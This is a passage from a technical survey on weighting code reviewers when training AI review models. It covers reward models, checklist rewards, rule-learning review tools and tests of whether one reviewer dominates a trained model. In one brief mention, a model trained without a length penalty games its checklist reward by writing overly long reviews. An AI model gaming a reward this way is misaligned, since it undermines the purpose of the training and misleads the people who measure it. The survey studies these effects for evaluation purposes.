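Such rules can also change how people behave. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that Community Notes contributors with minority views increasingly rated with the majority over time, and proved in a model that penalties for dissent increase conformity. The paper proposes weighting people by how stable their ratings are after accounting for the content and how high they usually rate. This would protect a consistent dissenter, but it wouldn't separate Ines's personal taste on early returns from her standards on locks, because she is equally consistent about both.

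*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) weights each rater by how well their ratings track quality beyond what viewpoint explains. It considers an expert who finds a flaw that most raters miss. The expert's weight rises only after later ratings agree with them, but few people return to rate an old review comment.

Claims about bugs are often easier to check than claims in social media notes. A failing test, a crash report or a later fix can show that Ines was right about a race condition, but no test can show that early returns are better. A trainer should set aside comments that make checkable claims, verify as many as possible and keep the confirmed ones at full weight, whatever the other reviewers thought. The trainer can then use the taste and reliability models to weight the rest. An unconfirmed claim may still be correct, since race conditions are hard to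 reproduce, so the trainer should get a second expert opinion on it rather than give it a low weight.

### Rewriting comments in a standard style

Another way to reduce a dominant reviewer's influence is to rewrite everyone's comments in the same style. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* tested such rewriting on 176,613 comments from the CodeReviewer data. The language model Llama 3.1 70B scored each comment for relevance, and the researchers removed 5,895 with low scores. The model then rewrote the remaining 170,718 to be clear, concise and polite, producing the CuREV data set. For a second version, CuREV+, the model rewrote only the 77,824 comments it had judged uncivil, unclear or wordy, using good human comments as examples.

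| | Original | CuREV | CuREV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments rewritten | – | 170,718 | 77,824 |
| Comments that begin with "consider" | – | 126,340 | 10,797 |
| Uncivil comments | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Comments that request a specific action | 62.6% | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| Similarity between comments (self-BLEU) | – | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| BLEU of a model trained to write comments | 7.71 | 11.26 | 11.05 |
| Exact matches when a model revises code | 408 | 445 | 463 |

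Full rewriting removed insults, grammatical errors and unnecessary words, but also much of the natural variation. Almost three-quarters of the comments in CuREV begin with "consider", compared with 6% in CuREV+. Questions, blunt objections and tentative suggestions often became the same kind of polite advice.

The rise in BLEU partly reflects this uniformity, because the test comments came from the same version of the data as the training comments and a repeated opening is easy to predict. The results for code revision are more informative, since the target was the developer's actual edit. A model that received the rewritten comments as instructions reproduced that edit more often. CuREV+ did best, but even it reproduced only 463 of 20,000 edits.

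Rewriting changes a reviewer's voice much more than their taste. Geva and colleagues found that models could recognise prolific reviewers by their writing, and rewriting may prevent this. But the instructions required Llama to preserve each comment's intent, so a request for an early return would remain one. One reviewer's demand to move constants to the top of a class became a polite suggestion that gave better organisation and standard practice as reasons. Rewriting could therefore make a personal preference look like a shared standard.

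One reviewer asked whether a function should return −1 or 0 for an invalid identifier. A language model rewrote the comment to recommend 0 and cite standard error-handling conventions, which the reviewer had not mentioned. A trainer who searched CuREV's rewritten comments for conventions would therefore find some that the model had added.

Rewriting can also remove signs of how much a reviewer cared. In CuREV+, 2,526 comments still begin with "nit", which reviewers use for minor points. In CuREV, "nit" isn't among the ten most common openings, the tenth of which occurs 1,035 times. If "consider" introduces both a fix for a crash and an optional rename, a model has less information to tell them apart. Before rewriting comments in a standard style, a trainer should therefore estimate taste and convention from the originals and record the reviewer, the module and any sign of urgency as separate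 labels.

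## Using reviewer weights in reward models, rubrics and stored rules

Trainers also turn review comments into rewards, grading checklists and written notes on a project's practices, and commercial review tools store the comments as rules. Each of these methods could weight comments by reviewer, but none of the systems below does.

### Rewards that copy one reviewer's request

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. CoRAL, the system in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, uses this method to train a model to write review comments. It starts with CodeLlama-7B, a language model for code, that has already had supervised training on 85% of 176,616 review rounds from the CodeReviewer data.

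CoRAL's first type of reward is similarity of meaning. A separate model converts the generated comment and the human reviewer's comment into embeddings, and the reward is higher the closer these are. A comment can therefore score well in different words. The second type measures whether the comment helps to fix the code. A second copy of CodeLlama, trained to carry out reviewers' requests, reads the code and the generated comment. The reward depends on how well its output matches the revision the developer really made, measured either by the second model's loss or by CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. In both cases the total reward is

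$$R = s - \lambda D$$

where $s$ is the score, $D$ measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from where they started, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. Without the penalty, the model might drift into meaningless text that happens to score well.

| Training | Median BLEU |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 7.05 |
| Reward: second model's loss | 7.31 |
| Reward: similarity to the human comment | 7.68 |
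| Reward: CrystalBLEU of the fix | 8.67 |

OpenAI's o3-mini also compared 1,000 pairs of comments. It chose the best version of CoRAL in 70% of them and the supervised model in 25%. On 100 pairs that the researchers also judged, its choices matched theirs 76 times.

Both types of reward treat one reviewer's request as the right answer. Suppose Ines's only comment on a pull request asks for an early return. The model could ask for the same thing, or it could point out that if a worker crashes, no worker can ever claim its job again. The first type of reward, similarity to Ines's comment, might be 0.9 for the request and 0.2 for the bug report. The second type would also rank the request higher, because the developer's real revision contains an early return and no fix for crashed workers. The model would learn to repeat Ines's preferences instead of reporting a real bug.

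Centellas-Claros and colleagues criticise the usual way of training comment generators because it treats every reviewer comment as an appropriate target, and so teaches models to reproduce the surface form of comments. CoRAL's rewards depend less on wording, but they are still based on the assumption that every comment is an appropriate target.

A reviewer weight could multiply $s$. With a weight of 0.3 for Ines, the gap between the two comments would shrink from 0.7 to 0.21, so the model would learn less from this example. It would still learn to prefer the early return, because no positive weight can reverse the order. Adding a second reviewer's comment could change the order. If Ravi had independently reported the crash problem, and the reward were the average similarity to both human comments, the two generated comments would tie at 0.55.

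Testing a weighted version of CoRAL would need little new data. CoRAL's review rounds come from the CodeReviewer revision data, and Lin and colleagues have already tagged most of that data with ownership figures for their loss-weighting experiments.

### A reward model trained on developers' reactions

The reward model in *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* scores a review without comparing it to a reference. It is Qwen3-8B, a general language model, with its final layer replaced by a small network that outputs one number. The training data contain 174,661 positive and 114,458 negative examples. An example is positive if someone resolved a comment on the commit and the lines the comment referred to later changed.

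Training adds a Bradley-Terry loss, computed on a positive and a negative review of the same change, to an accept-or-reject loss on single reviews. The trained model classified 75.0% of held-out examples correctly, or 74.3% without the full text of the reviewed file. Always answering "positive" would score about 60%, the share of examples that are positive. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not trained on these labels, scored 51.3%. This suggests that developers' reactions follow patterns that a general model doesn't detect from the text.

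Some of those patterns may reflect merge authority, which would make most of Ines's requests for early returns count as positive. The reward model isn't given her name, but it can learn that such requests succeed. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* uses the model to grade other models' reviews, so any bias from this would affect how those models are ranked. Using the reward model to train a reviewer would pass the bias on to that reviewer.

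A reviewer's weight is easy to add to the accept-or-reject loss, where it multiplies the term for each review. It is harder to add to the paired loss, because the two reviews may come from different people. If Ines wrote the positive review and Ravi the negative one, the trainer needs a single weight for the pair, such as the average of theirs. It is also unclear whether to use the reviewer's weight or that of the code's author, since the label records how the author responded to the comment. None of the benchmark's 22 data fields names the reviewer, but a trainer could look up the name from the repository and pull request number.

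### Checklists taken from merged code

*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no human comments. GPT-4o reads the description of a merged pull request and writes its own version of the change. It then compares that version with the code the project merged and turns the differences into review comments. The same differences also provide a checklist of points that a good review should mention.

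During reinforcement learning, the reward is the share of checklist items that a generated review covers, reduced if the review is much longer than the reference. The table shows scores on a benchmark of 2,500 pull requests, 250 of which need no comment.

| Model | Before training | After supervised training | After checklist rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.5 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 25.2 | 28.4 | 30.2 |
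| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 41.1 | – |

The best result, 41.1, came from supervised training alone, so it isn't evidence for the checklist reward. That reward added 1.6 points to the smaller model and 1.8 to the larger one. When a language model's overall judgement replaced the checklist, the smaller model scored 25.1 instead of 25.7, a small difference from a single comparison. Removing the length penalty barely changed the checklist score (25.4), but the model learned to write very long reviews that touched on more items.

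Leaving out reviewers' comments doesn't remove their taste, because the merged code still contains choices such as Ines's early returns. An early return can become a checklist item if GPT-4o's version has a nested condition there, but not if GPT-4o also returns early. The checklist therefore reflects the habits in which a project differs from GPT-4o, whether they are conventions or one maintainer's taste. The paper warns that such models may reinforce particular coding conventions and overlook valid but unusual solutions.

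A checklist does offer something that a weight on a person can't, because each item can have its own weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k v_k a_k}{\sum_k v_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is 1 if the review covers item $k$ and 0 if not, and $v_k$ is the item's weight. *Sphinx* weights all items equally. Suppose the checklist for Tomas's first submission has three items, and the trainer has already classified each as a standard, a convention or a matter of taste.

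| | Equal weights | Weights by type |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lock before checking the owner (shared standard) | 1 | 1 |
| Log a failed claim (project convention) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Return early (taste) | 1 | 0 |
| **Score of a review that mentions only the lock** | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **Score of a review that mentions logging and early returns** | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The weights reverse the order of the two reviews, which a weight on Ines's name could not do. Reviewer weights could still help set $v_k$. For instance, an item's weight could be the sum of the capped influence shares of the reviewers who ask for that kind of change. With a 25% cap, an item that only Ines asks for would get a weight of at most 0.25. The trainer should exempt confirmed bugs from this rule, or the race conditions that only she notices would lose weight too.

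The training algorithm also affects where a weight can go. *Sphinx* adapts a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several reviews of the same change. In its standard form, GRPO scores each review relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two reviews have rewards of 0.2 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and 1. Doubling both rewards because a senior maintainer approved the change gives 0.4 and 1.2, which still normalize to −1 and 1. A weight on the whole reward therefore cancels out, and a trainer who added one might conclude that reviewer weights don't matter. The weight has to multiply $A_i$ instead, or determine how often the change appears in training. Item weights don't cancel out, because they change the rewards relative to one another.

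### Lessons from a project's history

Much of what reviewers care about is specific to a project. *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025) attributes 48% of its system's failures to missing project-specific knowledge, such as coding standards. One way to supply this knowledge without changing the model is to write it down and include it in the model's input.

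In *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes such a document from a project's history. For each of 24 past commits, the agent reads a description of the task and tries to solve it without seeing the real solution. It then compares its attempt with the code the project accepted, and adds, corrects or removes lessons in the document. The lessons cover coding style, internal functions worth reusing, module boundaries and maintainers' preferences, such as how to handle errors. The agent reads the document before it starts a new task.

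The test used seven later tasks from the same private repository. The researchers built the lessons in four ways, varying whether the agent studied commits one after another or in parallel, and whether it used all 24 or only those in the same category as the task. File overlap is the number of files that both the agent and the real solution changed, divided by the number that either changed.

| How the agent built its lessons | File overlap, with lessons | File overlap, without |
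|---|---|---|
| One after another, all commits | 80% | 61% |
| In parallel, same category | 80% | 68% |
| In parallel, all commits | 81% | 72% |
| One after another, same category | 71% | 71% |

The largest gain, 19 points, is partly luck, because an agent without lessons should do equally well in every row, yet its overlap ranges from 61% to 72%. The average gain over the four rows is 10 points. With lessons, the agent's changes were also closer in length to the accepted ones in three of the four rows. In the first row, they were 69% longer than the accepted changes, compared with 159% longer without lessons.

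*Learning to Commit* concludes that its method produces contributions that fit expert maintainers' expectations, but no maintainer judged the results. Two language models compared the agent's code with the accepted solution. In the one setting with a published breakdown, they preferred the agent with lessons in 50% of comparisons on core logic and the agent without them in 25%. On code style, they preferred the agent with lessons in 27% and the agent without them in 38%. The lessons seem to have helped the agent find the right place and approach, but they did not improve its style, where a maintainer's taste would be easiest to see.

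That result gives little reassurance about taste, because the document is meant to record maintainers' preferences, yet the accepted solution is again the only one counted as right. The method also doesn't weight people, though a trainer could add weights when choosing the 24 commits. If Ines merged half of the project's changes, about 12 of the 24 would be hers, and a 25% cap would limit her to six. The agent could also note whose commits support each lesson, and keep a lesson about style only if it has support from at least two maintainers. With so few commits, many real conventions would fail this rule, so applying it would require a longer history.

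### Rules from a single reply

Commercial review tools build a similar memory from what developers tell them. According to CodeRabbit, when a developer replies to disagree with one of the tool's comments, the tool may turn the reply into a stored preference, called a learning. In its documentation's example, a developer rejects a suggestion to nest error handlers, explaining that the team prefers early returns with specific error codes. CodeRabbit stores an instruction to prefer such returns in authentication code, together with the developer's username.

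By default, one reply is enough to create a learning. The learning affects only that pull request until the merge, after which it applies to the whole repository if the repository is public. In a private repository, reviews use the whole organisation's learnings by default, so one team's preference can affect reviews of another team's code. Administrators can ask for a delay of up to 30 days in which to reject new learnings from chat, but a learning that nobody rejects takes effect automatically.

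Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation describes an even more direct route, in which commenting "@cursor remember" and a fact on any pull request creates a rule for future reviews. The rule can cover certain paths or the whole repository. The tool also proposes rules based on developers' reactions and replies to its comments, and on problems that it missed but human reviewers raised. Zhao writes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that a proposed rule becomes active as evidence for it accumulates, and that the tool can disable the rule if the response turns consistently negative. During the beta, more than 110,000 repositories enabled this feature and produced over 44,000 rules, or about two for every five repositories.

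Zhao also reports that developers now resolve nearly 80% of the bugs Bugbot flags before merging, up from 52% in July 2025. He attributes the improvement to earlier experiments, so it isn't evidence for learned rules. A high resolution rate also wouldn't show that a rule is a shared standard, for the same reason that a maintainer's track record doesn't.

Greptile has the strictest control over explicit rules. Only organisation or team administrators can create them in its dashboard. After about ten pull requests, the tool starts suggesting rules, which someone must approve before they take effect. A team can also keep its rules in a file in the repository and review changes to that file as it would any other code.

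Greptile also adjusts its behaviour without explicit rules. In an example from Greptile's *Memory and Learning*, one developer replies that the team prefers long, detailed functions in a certain part of the code, and the tool stops applying its length rule there. In another, it stops commenting on semicolons after developers ignore three such comments. The document's sample records count how often developers acted on each type of comment but don't identify the developers, so one person ignoring three comments would look the same as three people ignoring one each.

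| | CodeRabbit | Cursor Bugbot | Greptile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one person's comment change later reviews? | Yes, by default | Yes, with the "remember" command | Yes, but not as an explicit dashboard rule |
| Widest reach of a rule from feedback | The organisation | The repository | Depends on its scope |
| Approval before use | Optional, for chat learnings | Not required | Required for suggested rules |
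| What the tool records | Creator and number of uses | Issues found and acceptance rate | Number of uses and share of comments addressed |

None of the three companies describes giving some developers' feedback more weight than others'. Greptile's restriction comes closest, since it in effect gives administrators a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero in creating rules. But administrators are defined by their permissions, which don't imply any knowledge of the code.

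A better approval rule would count people rather than reactions. Suppose a tool suggests early returns 20 times. Ines gives 12 of these suggestions a thumbs up, and four colleagues react to two each, two of them approving both times and two rejecting both times. Then 16 of the 20 reactions are positive (80%), but only three of the five people are in favour (60%). With a 75% threshold, the early-return rule would pass if the tool counted reactions but not if it counted people. For claims about bugs, the tool could give more weight to people who know the subject or, better still, require a test.

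### How much feedback concerns local practice

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* gives the best available indication of what such tools would learn from replies. The table shows why developers rejected 17,500 of the 31,073 CodeRabbit comments (56.3%).

| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
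| The developer preferred another way of writing the code | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the scope of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

The second and third reasons concern local practice and make up 42% of rejections, or 24% of all the comments in the study. Developers rejected 31.6% of comments about maintainability and design for these reasons, compared with 21.1% of comments about how the program behaves. The two reasons' share of rejections rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month over two years, while the share of invalid comments fell by the same amount. As review tools make fewer mistakes, more of the remaining disagreement is about how a team wants to work.

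Most of these rejections would still make poor rules. Deliberate trade-offs are often temporary. In one case, CodeRabbit asked for error handling and the developer replied that they didn't intend to add any during the prototype phase. A tool that stored "don't ask for error handling" would give bad advice once the prototype went into production. Stated preferences, 18.3% of rejections, are the most promising candidates for permanent rules, but each comes from one developer, and the study can't establish whether it reflects a team convention or a personal taste.

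The percentages have other weaknesses. The study covers only the 9% of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments in these projects that received a reply, and developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree. GPT-5.1 sorted nearly all of the replies, with instructions to label a reply as a rejection unless it was clearly an acceptance or a discussion. When a developer said that a problem didn't exist, the reply was treated as correct without being checked, though some of the CodeRabbit comments rejected this way may have been right.

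The researchers also trained small models to predict rejections from the comment and the code. The best model reached an F1 score of 76%. If 56% of the test comments were rejections, as in the full data, always predicting "rejected" would score 72%, so the model had learned only a little. A filter built this way would also hide comments that developers tend to reject over taste, including some that other developers would have accepted.

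Asking developers why they closed a comment would be more reliable than inferring the reason from a reply. GitHub now lets them close a comment from its Copilot reviewer as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). A trainer could treat "Incorrect" as evidence about the code and "Won't fix" as evidence about local practice. An extra option for temporary exceptions would keep decisions about prototypes out of the permanent rules.

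### Inspecting and undoing a weight

A project may want to know how much Ines influences its review tool, or to reduce that influence after she leaves. How easily it can do so depends on where the weights are.

| Where the weight enters | What people can inspect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Whose comments appear, and how often | Rebuild the data set and retrain |
| Loss | The weight of each comment | Change the weights and retrain |
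| Checklist items | Each item, its weight and whether a review covered it | Change the weights; retrain if the checklist served as a reward |
| Rule approval | The text of the rule, and in some tools its creator and use | Delete the rule |

Sampling and loss weights are easy to list, but their effects are spread across a model's parameters, so nobody can pick out what the model learned from Ines. Both CoRAL and the *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* reward model use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Removing the added parameters is quick, but it removes everything the model learned in that stage, including Ines's knowledge of concurrency.

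A checklist is easier to question than a reward model, because a colleague who sees "return early" with a weight of 1 can object without knowing machine learning. Stored rules are the easiest to reverse. CodeRabbit, which calls them "learnings", advises teams to review them every quarter, including those from people who are no longer active. Teams can find these because CodeRabbit records who created each learning.

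A tool may not follow every rule. Cursor includes at most 100,000 characters of rules in a review and may leave some out, though it can list the ones it used. CodeRabbit acknowledges that its model sometimes gives learnings too little priority. A rule also has to be something a person can state, such as "Use early returns", so it makes sense to keep conventions in rules, where the team can see and vote on them. Training is better suited to skills that nobody can write down, such as Ines's ability to spot a race condition in unfamiliar code.

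Deleting a rule, like deleting a bot's comments, leaves its effects in the code. If a tool has asked for early returns for a year, a checklist or lessons document built from the merged code would treat them as a convention that many people follow. The project should therefore record which rules were active at each merge, and should not count revisions prompted by a rule as evidence for that rule.

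## Testing whether one reviewer dominates the trained model

A team can see from the reviewer weights how much each person counted in training, but it has to test the trained model to find out how much of each person's taste the model learned. No published study appears to have done this for a model trained on one project's reviews, so the methods below come mostly from research on annotators and on models that judge code.

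### Evidence that models learn the annotator

Geva and colleagues raised the problem in 2019. They trained BERT, an early language model, on three sets of questions written by paid workers. In one experiment they added the worker's ID to each question, and in another they trained the model to identify the worker from the question alone. They also tested the model on questions by workers absent from the training data.

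| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Share written by the top worker | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Accuracy without and with the worker's ID | 52.2%, 56.4% | 53.6%, 55.3% | 82.9%, 84.5% |
| Recognition of the most productive workers (F1) | 0.80 for the top worker | 0.76 to 0.91 | below 0.5 |
| Change in accuracy on five groups of unseen workers | −12 to −23 points | −10 to +7 points | −5 to +3 points |

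The last row compares each group with a random split of the same size. The losses were largest on OpenBookQA, the smallest dataset and the one with the most dominant worker. A project with 1,000 review comments, half of them by one person, resembles OpenBookQA much more than MNLI.

Larger models also learn how individual raters judge. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, on 147,297 ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness. Including the rater's ID greatly improved predictions of how raters seen in training would rate new texts, but did not help with unseen raters. Including age, gender, race and education helped less, again only for raters seen in training, and mostly for those whose combination of attributes was unique. Deleting reviewers' names may therefore not stop a model from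 learning one reviewer's preferences if the data still include details, such as a team or module, that identify that reviewer.

Review comments are free text, so they give a model more to recognise a reviewer by than ratings do. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who explained their judgements about pairs of sentences. A classifier identified the writer of a single explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. A dominant reviewer supplies hundreds of comments, which together reveal much more about their author than a single comment does.

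A model that seems to recognise a reviewer may only be recognising the code they work on. In *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020) identified who wrote a piece of code with 98% accuracy among 40 people in one data set, but with only 22% accuracy among 21 developers in more realistic data. They attribute much of the drop to "work context", such as a project's subject and conventions, which can reveal who wrote the code when each author has a separate project. Chen and colleagues guarded against a similar error by shuffling the writers' names among explanations of the same item. A team can shuffle reviewers' names within each module and check that the real names predict the comments better than the shuffled ones.

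### Splitting the data by reviewer

In a random split, A's comments appear in both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by predicting A's comments. Comments on the same pull request may also be divided between the two sets. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* warns about this leak and about a related one between successive versions of the same code. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measured such leaks in a model that predicts which lines a project will remove. The model ranked 83% of pairs of lines correctly when the data was split by file, about 75% when it was split by commit, and 72% when the model was tested on later code. A team should therefore keep all comments on a pull request in the same set and test on later reviews before it looks at individual reviewers.

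Accuracy then needs two averages. In the audit's example, A wrote 500 comments and 22 other people wrote the other 500. If the model is right on 90% of A's comments and 60% of everyone else's,

$$\text{per comment} = \frac{500 \times 0.9 + 500 \times 0.6}{1000} = 75\%, \qquad \text{per reviewer} = \frac{0.9 + 22 \times 0.6}{23} = 61\%$$

Reporting only the per-comment figure of 75% would overstate how well the model predicts a typical reviewer. The per-reviewer figure is less precise because twenty of the reviewers have only ten comments each. If the comments were independent, its margin of error would be about 6 points, compared with 2.5 for the per-comment figure.

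However, comments from the same repository are not independent. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long coding agents' pull requests took to resolve. He calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole repositories. A team can similarly resample reviewers, keeping each reviewer's comments together.

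The gap between 90% and 60% could mean that the model learned A's taste, but A may also be more consistent than other reviewers, or work on code where the right comment is easier to predict. Splitting the data by reviewer helps distinguish these explanations. The team trains on everyone except a group of occasional reviewers, tests on that group, and compares the result with a random split of the same size. If accuracy is about the same, what the model learned carries over to new reviewers. If accuracy is much lower on the held-out group, that suggests the model relied on having seen their reviews in training.

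The drop could also mean that the held-out reviewers' comments are hard to predict. Geva and colleagues tested this by moving 10% to 30% of a held-out worker's questions into the training data, while removing other questions to keep the size constant. If the questions were inherently hard, a few examples from the same worker would make little difference. Accuracy on the top workers' remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had not learned those workers' habits before. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI.

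The same test works on A. The team trains the model without A's comments, measures its accuracy on them, then adds 50 of them to the training data and measures again on the rest. A sharp rise means A's comments follow patterns the model couldn't learn from anyone else. Those patterns may be the storage module's conventions rather than A's taste, and the team can only tell which by checking other people's reviews in that module.

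Other studies already split data by person. Yu and colleagues kept each code reviewer's comments on one side of the split when they trained classifiers to tell a reviewer's earlier comments from later ones. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.74, while always guessing "later" would score 0.71. A random split might have hidden how small that gain was. *PersRM-R1* (2025) tested a personalised reward model on authors absent from its training data, but its standard test set had only five such authors, too few for a reliable average.

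A team building a general model should hold out whole projects as well. In *JavaVulBench* (2026), a model that detects security flaws in Java code had an F1 score of 0.446 on a random split and 0.298 on projects left out of its training data.

Pooled and per-person figures can be far apart in one data set and close together in another. Ghafouri and colleagues counted how often the same person gave two similar items scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, this happened in 19.9% of all pairs of similar items but in 56.4% of the median annotator's pairs, which suggests that the people who supplied most of the pairs were more consistent than the rest. In a second data set, where people rated how harmful requests were, the two figures were 35.7% and 36.7%, so the pooled figure describes a typical person well.

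### Retraining without the top reviewer

The next step is to train a second model from the same starting model, with the same settings but without A's comments, and to compare the two on separate tests of defects and taste. The defect test should use shared defects confirmed by a failing test or a later bug report, many of them found by people other than A. The taste test should cover choices on which A's colleagues disagree.

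Simply comparing models trained with and without A's reviews would raise false alarms. Removing A takes away half of the data, nine-tenths of the comments on storage and probably some of the best bug reports. Experienced reviewers tend to write more useful comments, although the difference can be small. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the reviewer had seen the file before in 87% of useful comments and 85% of the others. If the model trained without A misses more bugs, the cause may be the loss of A's expertise or just the smaller amount of data.

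The remedy is to train a third model after removing the same number of comments from each module, chosen at random. In the example, this removes 450 of the 500 storage comments and 50 of the 500 from the rest of the project. The second and third models are each trained on 50 comments about storage and 450 about everything else, but A wrote none of the second model's storage comments and about 45 of the third's. Suppose the three models score as follows on storage code.

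| | All comments | Without A | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defects caught | 72% | 55% | 60% |
| Pairs on which the model picks A's preferred style | 85% | 50% | 80% |

Removing A's comments lowers the model's defect detection rate by 17 points, but removing any 450 storage comments lowers it by 12. The other 5 points might reflect A's expertise, though with 200 test cases they could easily be chance. The result on taste is much clearer. The model's preference for A's taste falls by 5 points when random comments are removed and by 35 when A's are removed, so most of that preference comes from A's comments.

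The team should make this comparison separately for each module. Outside the storage module, A wrote only 10% of the comments, so the second and third models have nearly the same training data and should behave similarly.

| Without A, compared with random removal | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Taste changes, defects don't | The model had learned A's taste, so A's style comments should count for less |
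| Defects get worse, taste doesn't change | The model had learned A's expertise, so lowering A's weight would do harm |
| Both change | A's comments about bugs and about style need different weights |
| Neither changes | Other people's comments teach the same things, or the tests are too weak to tell |

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows why a comparison group matters. Seven annotators compared 60 pairs of stories, and one worked suspiciously fast. Leaving that person out moved the overall win rate by 2 to 4 points, but leaving out some of the slower annotators moved it about as much. Without that comparison, the shift might have looked like a problem. The study recalculated an average and didn't retrain a model, but the same reasoning applies to retraining without one reviewer.

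*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had 21 annotators who labelled different items, so removing one annotator would have affected only part of the data. The study instead removed one of the five votes on every item, and its results stayed stable. Most review comments come from a single reviewer, so a team can't remove one vote and keep the rest, and matching by module is the nearest equivalent.

Two training runs on identical data also differ by chance. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing single examples from a set of 1,024 by training a small model with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 runs. Removing half the data should have a much larger effect, so the team should need far fewer runs. The team should use the same seeds for all three models and add more seeds until the differences between models clearly exceed the differences between seeds.

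If retraining is too expensive, influence functions can roughly estimate how much each training example raised or lowered the model's loss on a chosen set of cases. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) flipped some of the labels in sets of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer or more flattering answers, and influence functions detected the altered labels better than the other methods it tested. A team would need to build a small set of cases for each preference it suspects, so this method can't find a preference that nobody suspects.

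### Pairs of equivalent code

A more direct test is to score two versions of the same code that differ only in the suspected preference. The team runs the project's tests on both to confirm that they behave alike. It should also prepare a version of each with a known defect, because what matters most is whether taste can outweigh a bug. Here is Tomas's function with Ines's early return but without the lock:

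```python
def claim(job, worker):
    if job.owner is not None:
        return False
    job.owner = worker
    return True
```

Suppose the reward model gives the four versions these scores.

| | Nested condition | Early return |
|---|---|---|
| With the lock | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Without the lock | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The early return adds 1.1 points and the lock adds only 0.8, so the model scores the faulty function with an early return above the correct one with a nested condition. If the lock added 3 points, the preference for early returns would only affect the ranking of versions that both work, which does much less harm.

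In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) ran a test of this kind on a public reward model, changing only the comments in short Python programs. The model picked the correct program 50.7% of the time when only the faulty one had comments, and 61.5% of the time when only the correct one did. Comments clearly influenced the choice, but the model was also bad at detecting the bugs, since it was wrong in almost two cases out of five even when the comments were on the correct program.

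A team could correct such a bias by subtracting the part of the score that the style predicts, but a correction fitted to early results might fail on Ines's other habits. Weon and Kang found that this kind of correction greatly reduced the effect of the comments. On three other styles of edit, the same correction overshot one effect, reduced another and made the third larger.

Testing only correct code can be misleading, because a change that looks like an improvement there may make the model worse at rejecting incorrect code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, made superficial changes to 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages, then asked language models which were correct. When they replaced the variable names in Python programs with random letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted more of the correct programs (73.0% instead of 64.2%)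 but rejected fewer of the incorrect ones (69.0% instead of 80.7%). The models tested are two years old, so the figures are more useful for designing a test than for measuring current models.

The team can also make the same change to both versions in a pair, which should leave their ranking unchanged. *reWordBench* (2025) does this by shortening variable names and removing unnecessary spaces in both the better and the worse Python program. If the tool reads stored rules, the team can run each pair with and without the rule in the model's instructions. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) includes a similar test, in which the instructions state a style preference and describe one of the two programs as matching it.

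The starting model may have learned to prefer early returns before it saw any of the project's reviews, including Ines's, because many programmers use them. The team should score the same pairs with the starting model and with all three models from the retraining test. Ines is the likely source only if the preference appears or grows during training on the project's reviews and shrinks when her comments are left out.

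If a model shows no preference, it may be unable to tell the versions apart. Paul and colleagues found that most reward models often scored code at random on criteria such as efficiency and security, and did worse on preferences from commits than on code from programming contests. The versions with a known defect serve as a control, because if a model can't detect a missing lock, its scores on early returns give little information.

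As another control, the team could plant a preference in a copy of the data and check whether the tests detect it. For example, it could alter A's comparisons so that they always favour a harmless feature, such as a particular order of imports. *BA-DPO* (2026) planted similar biases in about sixty simulated annotators with about 400 judgements each. A single average bias predicted no better than chance for the group whose bias ran against the average, while a separate estimate for each annotator came close to the best possible accuracy. A team that averages its results over all reviewers could miss one reviewer's preference in the same way.

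### Judgements from outside the project

Paired tests cover only the preferences that a team thought to test. To find others, the team can run the full model and the one without A on several hundred recent changes and collect the cases where the two models disagree. People who have never worked on the project then choose the better answer, without knowing which model gave it and with the order randomised. They should also say whether their choice concerns a defect or a preference.

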